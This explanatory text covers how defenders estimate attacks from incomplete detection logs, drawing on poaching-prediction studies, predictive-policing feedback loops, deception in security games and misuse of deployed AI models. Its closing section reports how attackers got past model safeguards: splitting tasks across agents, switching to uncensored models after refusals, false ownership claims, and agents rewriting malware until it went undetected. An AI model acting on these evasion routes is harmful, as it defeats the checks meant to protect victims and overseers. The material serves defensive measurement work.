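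The way researchers labelled the cells may help explain this. Gholami and Ford, who also used decision trees, counted a cell as attackable if rangers had found poaching there at any time in the five years of training data. If poachers return every year and rangers have a 30% chance of detecting them each year, five years of patrols will miss only about 17% of the attacked cells. Pooling the years removes many false negatives without a detection equation, but it hides changes over time.

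Gholami and Ford then built a hybrid model that used decision trees across the park and added an explicit model of missed attacks in areas with regular patrols and the most finds per kilometre.

In *Adversary models account for imperfect crime data*, Gholami, Mc Carthy and colleagues (2018) used a different system, iWare-E, which weights records by patrol effort because an empty record is more trustworthy if rangers walked a long way. They trained 16 models, each with a different minimum distance between 0 and 7.5 km. Each model used every cell with a find, but used cells without a find only if rangers had walked at least its minimum distance. The system then combined the models' predictions for each new cell, using weights that depended on the patrol effort there.

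The table shows average AUC for the test years 2014 to 2016.

| Model | Murchison Falls | Queen Elizabeth |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Hybrid | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| iWare-E with decision trees, current patrol effort included | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| iWare-E with decision trees, current patrol effort left out | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The last row comes from a later test by Xu and colleagues, who left out current patrol effort because it isn't known in advance. They also shortened the training period and changed how they weighted the votes, so the drop may have several causes. Leaving out current effort is an obvious candidate, since a model can use it to predict finds without learning anything about poachers. In the same test, decision trees without iWare-E scored 0.60 and 0.63, so weighting the records still helped.

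Even the models with high scores produced many false alarms. The best version of iWare-E for Queen Elizabeth had an AUC of 0.86 for 2016, but rangers had found poaching in only 18% of the cells it predicted as positive.

Leaving out some of the empty records can also bias the model. Suppose rangers find snares in 20 of 1,000 lightly patrolled cells and 60 of 1,000 heavily patrolled ones. If the training data excludes every lightly patrolled cell without a find, only 20 lightly patrolled cells remain, all of them attacked. Features common in lightly patrolled places, such as distance from a patrol post, may then be treated as strong signs of poaching. iWare-E also doesn't estimate a detection probability, so a park can't use it to work out how many attacks its rangers missed.

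### Why rangers' records cannot show which model is best

In all these comparisons, a cell counts as attacked only if rangers found something there. This can reverse the ranking of two models, as in the following example.

| Location | Cells | Attacked cells | Detection probability | Cells with finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near a road | 1,000 | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Remote | 1,000 | 400 | 10% | 40 |

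A model that correctly rates remote cells as riskier has an AUC of 0.62 for actual attacks but only 0.38 for rangers' finds, which is worse than guessing. A model that wrongly rates roadside cells as riskier has an AUC of 0.38 for actual attacks and 0.62 for finds. INTERCEPT's better scores therefore don't establish that it predicted poachers' behaviour better than CAPTURE did.

Gholami and Ford also used a measure designed for data with unreliable negatives:

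recall² / share of cells predicted to be attacked

Recall here is the share of cells with finds that the model predicted correctly. The measure avoids treating every empty record as a true negative, but it works only if the detected attacks are a fair sample of all attacks. In the example they aren't, so the roadside model scores 1.02 and the remote model 0.16. With complete records, they would score 0.22 and 0.89.

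A fairer test would need better labels. Rangers could search a random sample of cells thoroughly enough to miss very little, or a park could plant dummy snares to measure how often rangers find them in each type of terrain.

### What rangers found in the field tests

Field tests can at least check whether predictions hold up in places that rangers had rarely visited. In the first test, rangers spent a month patrolling two areas of about nine square kilometres each, which INTERCEPT had flagged as likely targets. They found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares, ten antelope snares and an active wire snare. *Evaluation of Predictive Models for Wildlife Poaching Activity through Controlled Field Test* (Gholami, Ford and colleagues, 2018) compared these results with historical records for the same places. In the category that includes most snaring, rangers made three separate finds that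 month, compared with a historical monthly average of 0.73.

The test had no control group, however. The researchers had deliberately chosen areas with few past patrols, so the historical average was low partly because rangers had seldom looked there. Sending them to any two neglected areas might also have increased the number of finds.

The next test, also in Queen Elizabeth, did include a comparison, between areas the hybrid model classified as high risk and areas it classified as low risk. Rangers patrolled 27 of these areas, each nine square kilometres, over eight months without knowing the ratings.

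| Predicted risk | Areas | Areas with snare finds | Snare finds | Distance walked | Finds per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 2 | 15 | 130 km | 11.5 |
| Low | 22 | 3 | 4 | 322 km | 1.2 |

These counts may cover only the first five months, because Gholami and Ford give the same total distance, about 452 km, in their five-month report.

The ninefold difference per kilometre depends heavily on one area. The published mean and standard deviation imply that one high-risk area had 12 of the 15 finds in high-risk areas and another had the remaining three. If the five areas with finds had been scattered at random among the 27, two or more of them would have been high-risk about 22% of the time. Snares often occur in clusters, so treating each find as an independent success would overstate the evidence.

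Gholami, Mc Carthy and colleagues later rescored the test areas with iWare-E. Their counts differ slightly from those in the table, with 22 finds over three periods. Of these, 20 were in areas that iWare-E rated as high-risk, compared with 17 for the hybrid. But iWare-E rated up to ten areas as high-risk, while the hybrid rated only five. The comparison reused data from existing patrols and wasn't a new field test.

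Xu and colleagues tested iWare-E in Murchison Falls and Srepok. They used three risk groups and again did not tell rangers the ratings. The table combines the two Murchison Falls trials and shows the first of the two Srepok trials.

| Park and dates | Predicted risk | Cells patrolled | Cells with finds | Share with finds | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, November 2017 to March 2018 | High | 54 | 23 | 43% | 269 km |
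| | Medium | 55 | 12 | 22% | 115 km |
| | Low | 23 | 3 | 13% | 58 km |
| Srepok, December 2018 to January 2019 | High | 42 | 14 | 33% | 104 km |
| | Medium | 40 | 5 | 13% | 111 km |
| | Low | 36 | 0 | 0% | 84 km |

In Murchison Falls, the share of cells where rangers found poaching rose with predicted risk, but so did patrol effort. Rangers walked about 5 km in each high-risk cell and 2 to 2.5 km in each of the others. Per 100 km walked, they found poaching in 8.6 high-risk cells, 10.4 medium-risk cells and 5.2 low-risk cells. This rate is biased against the high-risk group, because a cell counts only once however far rangers walk in it. The share of cells with finds is biased towards that group, because rangers walked farther there. Their choice of where to walk also suggests that they already suspected many of the places predicted to be high-risk.

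The Srepok trial is more convincing because rangers walked similar distances in all three groups. But the cells came from only 15 larger blocks, and neighbouring cells probably had similar levels of poaching, so Xu and colleagues' significance test makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Rangers found nothing in the 36 low-risk cells, so the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 8% on the share of such cells where they would find something. If patrols detect 30% of attacks, poachers could have attacked as many as 27% of the cells.

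Rangers in Srepok also removed more than a thousand snares in the first month, compared with two or three hundred in a typical month. This comparison has no control group, and the rangers had been asked to concentrate on selected areas. A comparison with patrols planned from the rangers' own judgement, or from a simple map of past finds, would better show how much the predictions helped.

### A 2025 model that uses each patrol visit

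CAPTURE treats a whole period of patrols in a cell as one observation. WildFlow, a system by Kong and colleagues, instead uses the result of each visit within a month. It combines an occupancy model with flow matching, which trains a neural network to gradually transform a starting guess into a realistic pattern.

WildFlow's training has two stages. In the first, one network estimates the probability of poaching in each cell, and another estimates the chance that a visit will detect it, given the terrain and the distance walked. Both networks are trained together to make the recorded visits as likely as possible. In the second stage, a flow-matching model learns to reproduce the resulting map of poaching risk from each cell's features and the previous month's patrols. It starts from the predictions of a simple linear model instead of random noise, because there is too little data to learn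 from scratch. It also passes information between neighbouring cells, so patrols in one can affect the predicted risk in another.

Kong and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the precision–recall curve, which roughly averages a model's precision over all levels of recall. WildFlow averaged 0.411 in Murchison Falls, against 0.384 for the next-best model, and 0.205 in Queen Elizabeth, against 0.186 for a simple logistic occupancy model. At least one other model beat WildFlow in three of the eight test years. The tests covered only groups of cells around places with many past finds, so the results may not apply to whole parks.

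Removing the detection network lowered WildFlow's average score in Murchison Falls from 0.41 to 0.30. This drop doesn't confirm that the model separates attacks from detection correctly, because the detection network uses the actual distance walked on each visit, which helps to predict finds whether or not the estimated attack rate is right. Kong and colleagues couldn't observe actual poaching, so they tested the predicted chance of at least one find. That chance combines attack and detection, so a model can predict it well even if it gets both parts wrong.

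If rangers have already cleared a cell that month, WildFlow's likelihood also counts a later visit that finds nothing as a missed detection. This error leads occupancy models to overestimate poaching.

Kong and colleagues planned field pilots in which rangers wouldn't know the risk ratings and would patrol each risk group about equally. This would avoid the main weakness of the Murchison Falls test.

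### Whether patrols deter poachers or move them

Even an accurate map of poaching wouldn't show how poachers respond to patrols. *Game Theory on the Ground* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that rangers remove only 10% of snares. Rangers also rarely catch poachers. Only 111 of the 89,491 patrol observations in Queen Elizabeth National Park from 2010 to 2016 were sightings of poachers, and 54 of those led to arrests or fines. If patrols greatly reduce poaching, they probably do so mainly by deterring poachers.

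CAPTURE's weight on patrol coverage is one source of evidence. For the poaching of non-commercial animals from December to February, Nguyen and colleagues reported these weights:

| Year | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on coverage | −10.69 | −4.35 | −0.70 | −2.21 | −1.78 | −17.39 |

All six weights are negative, as expected if patrols deter poachers, but they vary widely in size. Ten percentage points of extra coverage would reduce the odds of an attack by 7% with the 2011 weight and by 82% with the 2014 weight. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that patrols had a greater effect on poachers in 2014 than in 2013.

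Unstable estimation seems at least as likely an explanation. If each weight comes from one of the overlapping four-year training periods, the 2013 and 2014 estimates share three years of data, so poachers' behaviour would have had to change drastically to produce such a jump. In CAPTURE, coverage also affects both attack and detection, and a small change in the estimated detection rate can alter the apparent deterrent effect. The weights are therefore weak evidence of deterrence and no basis for predicting how much poaching an extra patrol would prevent.

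Changes in detection also complicated earlier studies. Xu and colleagues describe work by Benjamin Ford, which showed that patrols found fewer snares in places where they went from heavy to light. The earlier heavy patrols may have deterred poachers, but lighter patrols also miss more of the snares that are there. Anthony Dancer looked for deterrence across whole parks and found it at only one of four sites, where the correlation was weak.

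Xu and colleagues tried to solve this problem by including both current and past patrol effort in one equation:

log odds of a find = *a*ᵢ + *β* × current effort + *γ* × past effort

Each cell has its own constant *a*ᵢ for its lasting attraction to poachers. The coefficient *β* accounts for rangers detecting more when they walk further, so a negative *γ* should indicate deterrence.

The estimate of *γ* was negative in both parks and for every time period tested. In the three-month data for Queen Elizabeth, it was −0.077, which means one standard deviation of extra patrolling in one quarter reduced the odds of a find in the next by about 7%. In the yearly data, it was −0.306, a reduction of 26%.

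These results were published without standard errors. In the yearly data, both parks also have the same *β* (2.159) and *γ* (−0.306), although rangers find poaching about three times as often in Murchison Falls. It is hard to explain how two separate datasets could give the same values, so the second park shouldn't count as independent confirmation until someone has checked the calculations.

A negative *γ* could also arise without deterrence. Rangers who patrol more also remove more snares, leaving fewer to find in the next period even if poachers keep setting them at the same rate. Alternatively, rangers may patrol more during a temporary surge in poaching, which then ends on its own.

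When Xu and colleagues replaced past patrol effort with past finds, the coefficients were again negative, and in most cases larger. They concluded that poachers notice missing snares more than they notice passing rangers. But giving each cell its own constant can produce a negative coefficient by itself. If rangers found poaching in each cell in exactly one of seven years, chosen at random, the year after a find would never have another, while a year after no find would have a one-in-six chance of one. Finds would seem to prevent further finds even though one year had no effect on the next. This bias is greatest when there are few periods, and the yearly data did produce the largest coefficients.

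The evidence for displacement is weaker. Xu and colleagues added the number of past finds in neighbouring cells to the model and got positive coefficients, from 0.38 to 0.56 depending on the size of the neighbourhood. They interpreted this as poachers moving away from places where rangers had found their snares. However, the same pattern would also appear if poaching spread, or if a gang worked one part of the park for several months. The cell constants account for permanent hotspots but not temporary ones. The model also used past finds rather than past patrols, so it didn't directly test whether extra patrols push poachers into neighbouring cells.

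A park could test for deterrence and displacement by choosing at random which areas receive extra patrols for a month. In the following month, rangers would search those areas, their neighbours and distant control areas with equal effort, and count only newly set snares. Compared with the control areas, fewer new snares in the extra-patrol areas would indicate deterrence, and more in the neighbouring areas would indicate displacement. If the terrain was similar, the ratio of snares found between areas would also estimate the ratio of attacks, unless poachers responded to the extra patrols by hiding their snares better.

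## How attackers and enforcement change the data

A defender's actions can change what appears in the log. When a company improves its filter, some attackers may give up and others may switch to another method, so the next month's detections reflect both the better filter and the attackers' response.

### Fewer detections, same number of attempts

Suppose the chatbot with three routes receives 5,000 attempts a month, of which the filter detects 1,000. The company then raises its detection of role-play attempts from 60% to 80%. Attackers notice that role-play works less often, and its utility to them falls by 1. With *λ* = 1, the logit multiplies role-play's weight by exp(−1), or 0.37, and leaves the other two weights unchanged:

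role-play's new share = (0.2 × 0.37) / (0.2 × 0.37 + 0.3 + 0.5) = 8%

Encoded text rises to 34% of attempts and split requests to 57%.

| Route | Attempts before | Detected before | Attempts after | Detected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 1,000 | 600 | 421 | 337 |
| Encoded text | 1,500 | 300 | 1,717 | 343 |
| Split request | 2,500 | 100 | 2,862 | 114 |
| Total (before rounding) | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 795 |

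Detections fall by a fifth although attackers still make 5,000 attempts, and undetected attempts rise from 4,000 to about 4,205. The filter is at least as good as before on every route, but its overall detection rate drops from 20% to 16% because attackers have moved to the routes where it is weakest. A defender who assumed 20% would estimate about 3,970 attempts and report a large drop in attacks. Dividing each route's detections by that route's current detection probability, then adding the results, gives the correct total of 5,000.

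The result depends heavily on how strongly attackers react. With 5,000 attempts in every case, detections would rise to about 1,145 if role-play's utility fell by only 0.1, but would stay at 1,000 if it fell by 0.41.

The example also assumes that nobody gives up. Suppose instead that there are 10,000 potential attackers, half of whom made an attempt before the change. If they can choose not to attack, attempts would fall to about 4,660, detections to 741 and undetected attempts to 3,920. The better filter would then reduce the number of attempts that get through, but total detections would be about the same as in the first case.

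The 795 figure also depends on the logit's proportional split of the 579 displaced attempts. Total detections would be about 853 if all of these attempts moved to encoded text, and about 760 if they all moved to split requests.

Detections on the other two routes are more informative than the total, provided that the detection probabilities on those routes haven't changed. These detections would rise from 400 to 458 if every displaced attacker switched routes, and would stay at 400 if they all gave up. However, the difference between the two months has a standard error of about 29 due to chance, so one month of data would barely distinguish these explanations.

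### Searching where attacks were found before

A defender with few reviewers or rangers tends to send them where they found attacks last time. Searching those places more produces more finds, which seem to justify even more searching there. The log can therefore make one place look far worse than another even if attacks are equally common in both.

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) simulated this feedback loop with PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other American cities used to decide where to patrol. PredPol is based on a model of earthquake aftershocks, in which each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate nearby. Lum and Isaac applied it to drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and compared the results with a synthetic population of likely drug users based on public health data. When the simulated police found extra crime in the places PredPol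 had selected, its predictions moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use, and it kept selecting the same neighbourhoods.

That comparison assumes that people commit drug crimes near their homes. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, defends this assumption in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* by noting that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, not dealing. It also argues that the feedback doesn't depend on these estimates, because even a representative set of records becomes unrepresentative once the algorithm directs where police look.

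*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves how extreme the feedback loop can become in a simple model. An urn contains balls of two colours, which represent crimes that past patrols found in areas A and B. Each day, an officer draws a ball, patrols the matching area and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the officer adds another ball of that colour.

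Suppose patrols find crime on 10% of days in A and 11% in B. If B has a share *x* of the balls, its expected share of new balls is

0.11*x* / [0.11*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*)]

B's share of new balls is always greater than *x* while both colours remain. At *x* = 50%, B gets 52.4% of new balls, which matches its true share of crime. But once B has 52.4% of the balls, it gets 54.8% of new ones, and so on. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually receives all the patrols. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run split is random and depends on the starting balls, so the police never learn that the rates are equal.

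The proof's long-run result can take an extremely long time to appear. Ignoring chance, an urn that starts with equal numbers of A and B balls must grow about 70-fold before B has 60% of the balls, and about 17-billion-fold before B has 90%. When crime rates are this similar, old records and early luck matter more in practice than the long-run result.

The loop speeds up when the rates differ more or when old finds expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols in two areas of Oakland, giving each recorded incident a 1% chance of being dropped each day. One area started with 609 recorded incidents, 99% of the total, and the other with 7. Their estimated rates of drug use were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. On those estimates, the first area should receive 61% of patrols, but the simulation moved towards sending it every patrol.

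Residents' crime reports provide information from places the police didn't visit. If the model gives equal weight to these reports and to crimes found by patrols, B's share in the 10% and 11% example settles at 53.6% instead of 100%. This result is close to the correct 52.4%, but it assumes that residents in both areas report crime at its true rate.

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data by discarding finds in proportion to how often police visit an area. Suppose patrols go to A on 900 days and to B on 100, and find crime on 10% of days in both. The records show 90 finds in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of the finds in A and 10% of those in B leaves 9 in each. Dividing the finds by the patrol rates instead gives 90/0.9 = 100 and 10/0.1 = 100, which is the Horvitz–Thompson method and keeps all the data. In simulations, discarding finds in this way brought PredPol's predictions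 close to the correct ratio on average, though they remained noisy.

This correction adjusts only for how often the defender searches, not for how well each search works. If patrols in B find only half as large a share of crimes as patrols elsewhere, B will still appear to have half its true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues assume that searches are equally effective everywhere, and warn that their solution may fail otherwise.

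### Attackers who mislead the defender's model

An attacker who expects to return may care about what the defender learns from each attack. If the defender decides what to guard by estimating attackers' preferences from past attacks, the attacker can gain by pretending to have different preferences.

Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, give an example with three targets and one guard.

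| Target | Defender, if guarded | Defender, if unguarded | Attacker, if guarded | Attacker, if unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The defender's best plan against an honest attacker is to guard each target a third of the time. Each target is then worth 1/3 to the attacker. The usual convention is that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, so the attacker chooses target 3, which also gives the defender 1/3.

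Now suppose the attacker behaves as if target 1 were worth 3 when unguarded and −1 when guarded, with suitable false values for the other targets. The defender responds by guarding target 1 two-thirds of the time, target 2 one-third of the time and target 3 never. The attacker then attacks target 3 and gets 1, while the defender gets 0. This attack is consistent with the pretence because all three targets would be equally attractive to an attacker who really had the false preferences.

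Nguyen and Xu prove that if the attacker can imitate any preferences, the best deception leads the defender to the maximin plan, whatever the attacker really wants. This limits the damage, because maximin guarantees the defender a minimum payoff. But the defender gains nothing from the attack data, since maximin doesn't require any.

Deception doesn't help the attacker in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, because the defender's best plan against an honest attacker is already the maximin plan, the one with the best worst-case outcome. It can help when the two sides value targets differently. In the example, the attacker wants target 3, but the defender loses nothing from an attack on it, even when it is unguarded. The maximin result is specific to security games, but *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) raises the same concern about learning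 from an opponent in leader–follower games generally.

Nguyen and Xu's calculation leaves out what the attacker loses while the defender is still learning. Suppose that during this period the defender guards target 1 half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. An honest attacker would choose target 2 or 3 and expect a payoff of 0.5. The pretender has to attack target 1, with an expected payoff of −0.5, and so gives up 1 point per attack. After the defender changes plan, the pretender gains an extra 2/3 of a point per attack. The pretender therefore gains overall only by making more than 1.5 later attacks for each attack made during the learning period. If the defender had instead guarded all three targets equally while learning, every target would have had an expected payoff of 1/3, and the attacker would have lost nothing by pretending.

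*Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) models this trade-off. The defender starts with a probability for each possible type of attacker and updates it after every attack using Bayes' rule. An attack that every type would make equally often doesn't change the probabilities, so an attacker may give up the best immediate target to avoid revealing its type. In the last round, the attacker has no reason to deceive because deception can't bring any future benefit. In the paper's computational experiments, a defender who took deception into account lost much less to it than one who didn't. However, that defender already knew the possible types and how likely each was.

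Many logs combine attacks by different people, and one attacker may be enough to distort the fitted model. *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games* (Nguyen, Sinha and He, 2021) studies a single deceptive attacker among honest ones, when the defender fits one *λ* to them all. Suppose one of two routes is worth 1 point more to attackers than the other. With *λ* = 1, 100 honest attacks would divide about 73 to 27. If a deceptive attacker adds 25 attacks on the worse route, the estimated *λ* falls to log(73/52), or about 0.34, and the defender concludes that attackers respond to payoffs only about a third as strongly as the honest ones do.

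The deceptive attacker gives up a point on each of those 25 attacks but shares any benefit from a worse defence with all the other attackers. Deception is therefore more plausible for a large, persistent attacker than for someone who makes only one of the month's 5,000 attempts. The attacker also needs to understand fairly well how the defender learns from the log.

### Random checks, dated records and refitting

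Reserving some effort for randomly chosen places or conversations gives each one some chance of being selected, which makes it possible to correct for the feedback loop. It also lowers the expected number of finds. Suppose rangers have 100 patrol days a month and find snares on 20% of days at known hotspots but on only 5% of days at random locations. Moving 10 days from hotspots to random locations lowers the expected number of days with finds from 20 to 18.5.

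The larger difficulty is that the random patrols yield only one find every two months, so collecting the 25 finds needed for a relative standard error of 20% would take more than four years. The defender could pool similar places or reserve more days for random patrols, but conservation experts consulted for the patrol-planning system LIZARD said that rangers couldn't spare time purely for gathering data.

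The defender should also record the date of every change to the filter, the patrol plan or the labelling rules, and let the model's attack rates differ between periods. Shorter periods reveal changes sooner but contain fewer detections. At 40 detections a month, the relative standard error is about 16% for one month's total and 5% for a year's. Giving less weight to old records does not by itself stop a feedback loop, since the Oakland simulation developed a runaway loop even though it dropped old records.

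After each change in enforcement, the defender needs to measure detection probabilities again and refit the choice model. It needs to do this even for routes that the change didn't directly affect, because attackers who switch to those routes may be easier or harder to detect than the ones already there.

New measurements require more seeded attempts and expert reviews, and frequent changes leave little data from each period. Applying a new filter to a random half of accounts first would help separate its effect from changes that were already happening. But attackers with several accounts may switch to those that still have the old filter, which would make the new one seem better at preventing attacks than it is.

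### Balancing search against learning

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of choosing repeatedly between options whose rewards are unknown. It is named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler facing several of them has to decide how often to play the one that has paid best so far and how often to test the others, which may pay more or less. *Dual-Mandate Patrols* (Xu, Bondi and colleagues, 2020) applies the model to rangers who need to find snares now and also learn where to look next.

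Their algorithm, LIZARD, gives each combination of place and patrol effort an optimistic score:

score = average finds so far + √[3 log(*t*) / (2*n*)]

Here *t* is the number of patrol days so far and *n* is the number of times rangers have tried that combination. Suppose that after 100 days rangers have searched one place 50 times and found snares on 30% of visits, and have searched a second place 5 times and found nothing. The first place scores 0.30 + 0.37 = 0.67 and the second scores 0 + 1.18 = 1.18. The second scores higher because five visits are too few to rule it out, and its score will fall if rangers keep finding nothing there.

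LIZARD then tightens these scores by assuming that places with similar terrain give similar results and that more effort never reduces the expected finds. It chooses the combination of places and effort levels with the highest total score that the available rangers can cover. Because it estimates each place separately, 100 places and 10 effort levels require only 1,000 estimates, rather than one for each of the 10¹⁰⁰ plans possible before any limit on total effort.

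LIZARD uses the results of old patrols in its averages but leaves those visits out of *n* when it calculates the second part of the score. If rangers had visited a good place hundreds of times and a bad one never, counting the old visits would make the bad place look attractive for a long time.

Xu and colleagues measure performance by regret, the expected number of finds lost by not using the best plan from the start:

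regret after *T* days = *T* × expected daily finds under the best plan − expected finds under the plans used

They prove that if LIZARD gradually allows finer choices of patrol effort, its regret over *T* days grows no faster than a constant times *T*^(2/3)(log *T*)^(1/3). The average regret per day therefore approaches zero, which makes LIZARD a "no-regret" algorithm. Patrolling for eight times as long roughly halves the guaranteed limit on average daily regret.

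The guarantee doesn't fully apply to the version intended for rangers, who need simple instructions such as "patrol for 30 minutes". Fixed effort levels add a rounding error that can recur every day, so the average regret may never reach zero. The guarantee also doesn't ensure good results in the first year, when losing animals to experiments would harm a park most.

Xu and colleagues therefore also tested the fixed-effort version in simulations of 500 patrol days, about a year and a half. On their scale, 0 was the performance of a fixed plan based on about two months of old records, and 100 was that of the best possible plan. LIZARD scored between 71 and 93 in four settings based on data from Srepok, and between 38 and 55 in four synthetic ones. An earlier algorithm, MINION, scored below zero in all eight, so exploring with it for 500 days was worse than continuing with the old plan.

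These simulations assume that a given level of patrol effort in a given place always has the same chance of finding an attack. Real poachers may move when patrols change, and then the best plan changes too and the proof no longer applies. LIZARD also counts detected attacks as its reward, so a patrol that deterred every poacher would score zero. This reward would tend to direct patrols away from places where attacks are common but hard to detect.

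Defenders who use a bandit algorithm still need random checks to estimate the total number of attacks. LIZARD, for example, always picks the plan with the highest score, so on any given day most places have no chance of being searched. Defenders should therefore assign some searches at random, record the selection probabilities, and base the estimate on those searches.

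## Estimating attacks on a deployed AI system

An AI company can know much more about its attackers than a park can, because its log may contain every word they typed. The methods described so far still apply, but the company first has to decide what to count, because one attacker can send thousands of messages and the log doesn't mark where one attack ends and the next begins.

### Messages, conversations, accounts, people and campaigns

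Suppose one person opens five accounts, holds eight conversations on each and sends 25 messages in every conversation. The log then contains 1,000 messages, 40 conversations and five accounts, all from the same person. If that person belongs to a group with a shared goal, the group's whole operation is one campaign.

| Unit | Useful for | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Testing a filter | One persistent user can dominate the count |
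| Conversation | Random audits | One task may span several conversations |
| Account | Planning bans | People share, steal and replace accounts |
| Person | Comparison with surveys | The company rarely knows who is typing |
| Campaign | Judging possible harm | Analysts must decide which accounts belong together |

Counting prompts rather than campaigns can greatly change the estimate. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that apparently tried to copy the reasoning ability of Google's Gemini model. If a company received 5,000 other forbidden prompts in the same month, this campaign would account for about 95% of the total.

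The number of accounts in a log is a poor estimate of the number of people using them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole API keys, codes that let software use a model at the owner's expense. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests would appear in the log under the victim's account, alongside its ordinary traffic. One attacker can also appear as several accounts by opening a new one after each ban. The blog post *ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards* gives this as a reason to doubt that bans work.

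Thousands of people may use a single business customer's account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's most capable public model at the time, says that such customers can attach an identifier for each end user. If a customer doesn't do this, OpenAI sees only one account and can't tell who made which request.

### Tasks split over several conversations

OpenAI's threat model includes users who combine harmless-looking steps across sessions, accounts and products. Talos, Cisco's security research group, found attackers doing this. One toolkit, Hephaestus, split each break-in among more than a dozen specialised AI agents, none of which had the full objective. Talos found little or no sign that the models had refused.

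Splitting a task breaks the count if the detections and the detection probability use different units. Suppose attackers carry out 100 tasks, each spread over ten conversations, and the filter has a 4% chance of detecting each conversation. If these chances are independent, the filter detects at least one conversation in

1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 34%

of the tasks. A defender who links the conversations correctly will therefore know of about 34 tasks. Dividing 34 by 34% gives the right answer of 100, but dividing it by the 4% for single conversations gives 850. Independence also matters, because an attacker whose style fools the filter once will probably fool it again. The chance of detecting a task could then be close to 4% after all.

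If an attacker splits a task into conversations that are each harmless by themselves, neither the filter nor an expert reviewer will recognise the attack, and auditing more single conversations won't help. The defender could instead read a month's history from each account in a random sample. This intrudes further on innocent users and still misses tasks spread over several accounts.

Counting campaigns from a sample of accounts requires another adjustment, because a campaign with more accounts is more likely to be sampled. Suppose the defender samples one account in 1,000, and investigators trace a sampled account to a campaign with 20 accounts. That account represents 1,000 accounts but only 1,000/20 = 50 campaigns. If investigators find only five of the 20 accounts, they will count 1,000/5 = 200 campaigns instead of 50.

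Logs sometimes lack the information needed to link requests. OpenAI runs a monitor that looks for misbehaviour by its own AI agents, and some requests reach it without a lasting conversation identifier. The monitor can check each of these requests but can't join them into a sequence. Analysts looking for misuse by users would have the same difficulty with such requests.

### Attempts that leave no usable record

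Some customers have contracts under which the company doesn't keep their data. OpenAI says its commitments to these customers mean it can't always give a detailed explanation when the monitor stops a conversation. The company can still count a filter's flags on this traffic as it arrives, but it can't audit the traffic later.

Attackers can also switch to another model. Talos describes a Spanish-speaking operator who wanted to find weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. When the first model resisted, the operator switched to an uncensored one, which did the work. In at least one case, the operator's AI agent then copied an app's database with more than 1,300 users. The log kept by the first model's provider would show an attempt the model had apparently stopped, although the attack continued elsewhere.

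People can run openly published models on their own computers, where no company keeps a log. A company can estimate attempts on its own service, but that number may fall only because attackers have switched to these models.

### What public misuse reports select for

Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. The report says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Because Anthropic's investigators chose which cases were worth publishing, the share of cases involving each method or country would not be an estimate of how most attackers behave.

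These cases are still useful, because a single one can prove that a behaviour occurs. One suspected Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, then rewrite and rebuild the malware until it went undetected. The group was evading antivirus tools, not Anthropic's filters, but if attackers treated a chatbot's filter the same way, its detection probability could fall much faster than in Piet and colleagues' nine-month test, where attackers didn't try to evade the detector.

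Anthropic also says it found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards. The safeguards may have discouraged attackers, or attackers may have had little access to these models or avoided detection. Without an estimate of the detection probability, we can't tell which of these explains the absence of known cases.

Google's report, which mainly covers the last quarter of 2025, selects cases differently. Many concern groups that Google already tracks, some linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Analysts can connect these groups' use of Gemini with their activity elsewhere. For example, one group asked Gemini to find email accounts and soon afterwards targeted all of them in a phishing campaign. This gives Google evidence of misuse that a filter reading only the prompts might miss. However, Google Threat Intelligence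 Group also says it disrupted campaigns by using attackers' mistakes in operational security. Attackers who made no such mistakes are less likely to appear in the report.

Talos got its evidence from outside the AI companies. Coding assistants save logs of their users' prompts on the machine where they run, and Talos collected many of these logs from machines that attackers had used. One operator left 64 sessions, in which the model ran more than 500 commands. Another left five sessions about building a bulk-email system.

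These logs don't depend on whether an AI company's filter flagged anything, so they could help measure the filter's detection probability. The company could match the recovered sessions to its own records and check how many it had flagged. But 64 sessions from one operator provide much less evidence than sessions from 64 operators, because one operator probably used the same wording and tactics throughout.

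Talos concluded that safeguards gave little protection and that attackers seldom needed clever techniques. Many claimed to own the system they were attacking or said they were taking part in a security competition. These claims may work less often than the sample suggests, because attackers who gave up after one refusal would leave short logs that attracted little attention, and careful attackers would delete their logs. Talos also had trouble telling criminals from legitimate security testers, even though it could read the prompts, so an expert auditor at an AI company would probably have trouble too.

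### Rates from conversations and from a survey

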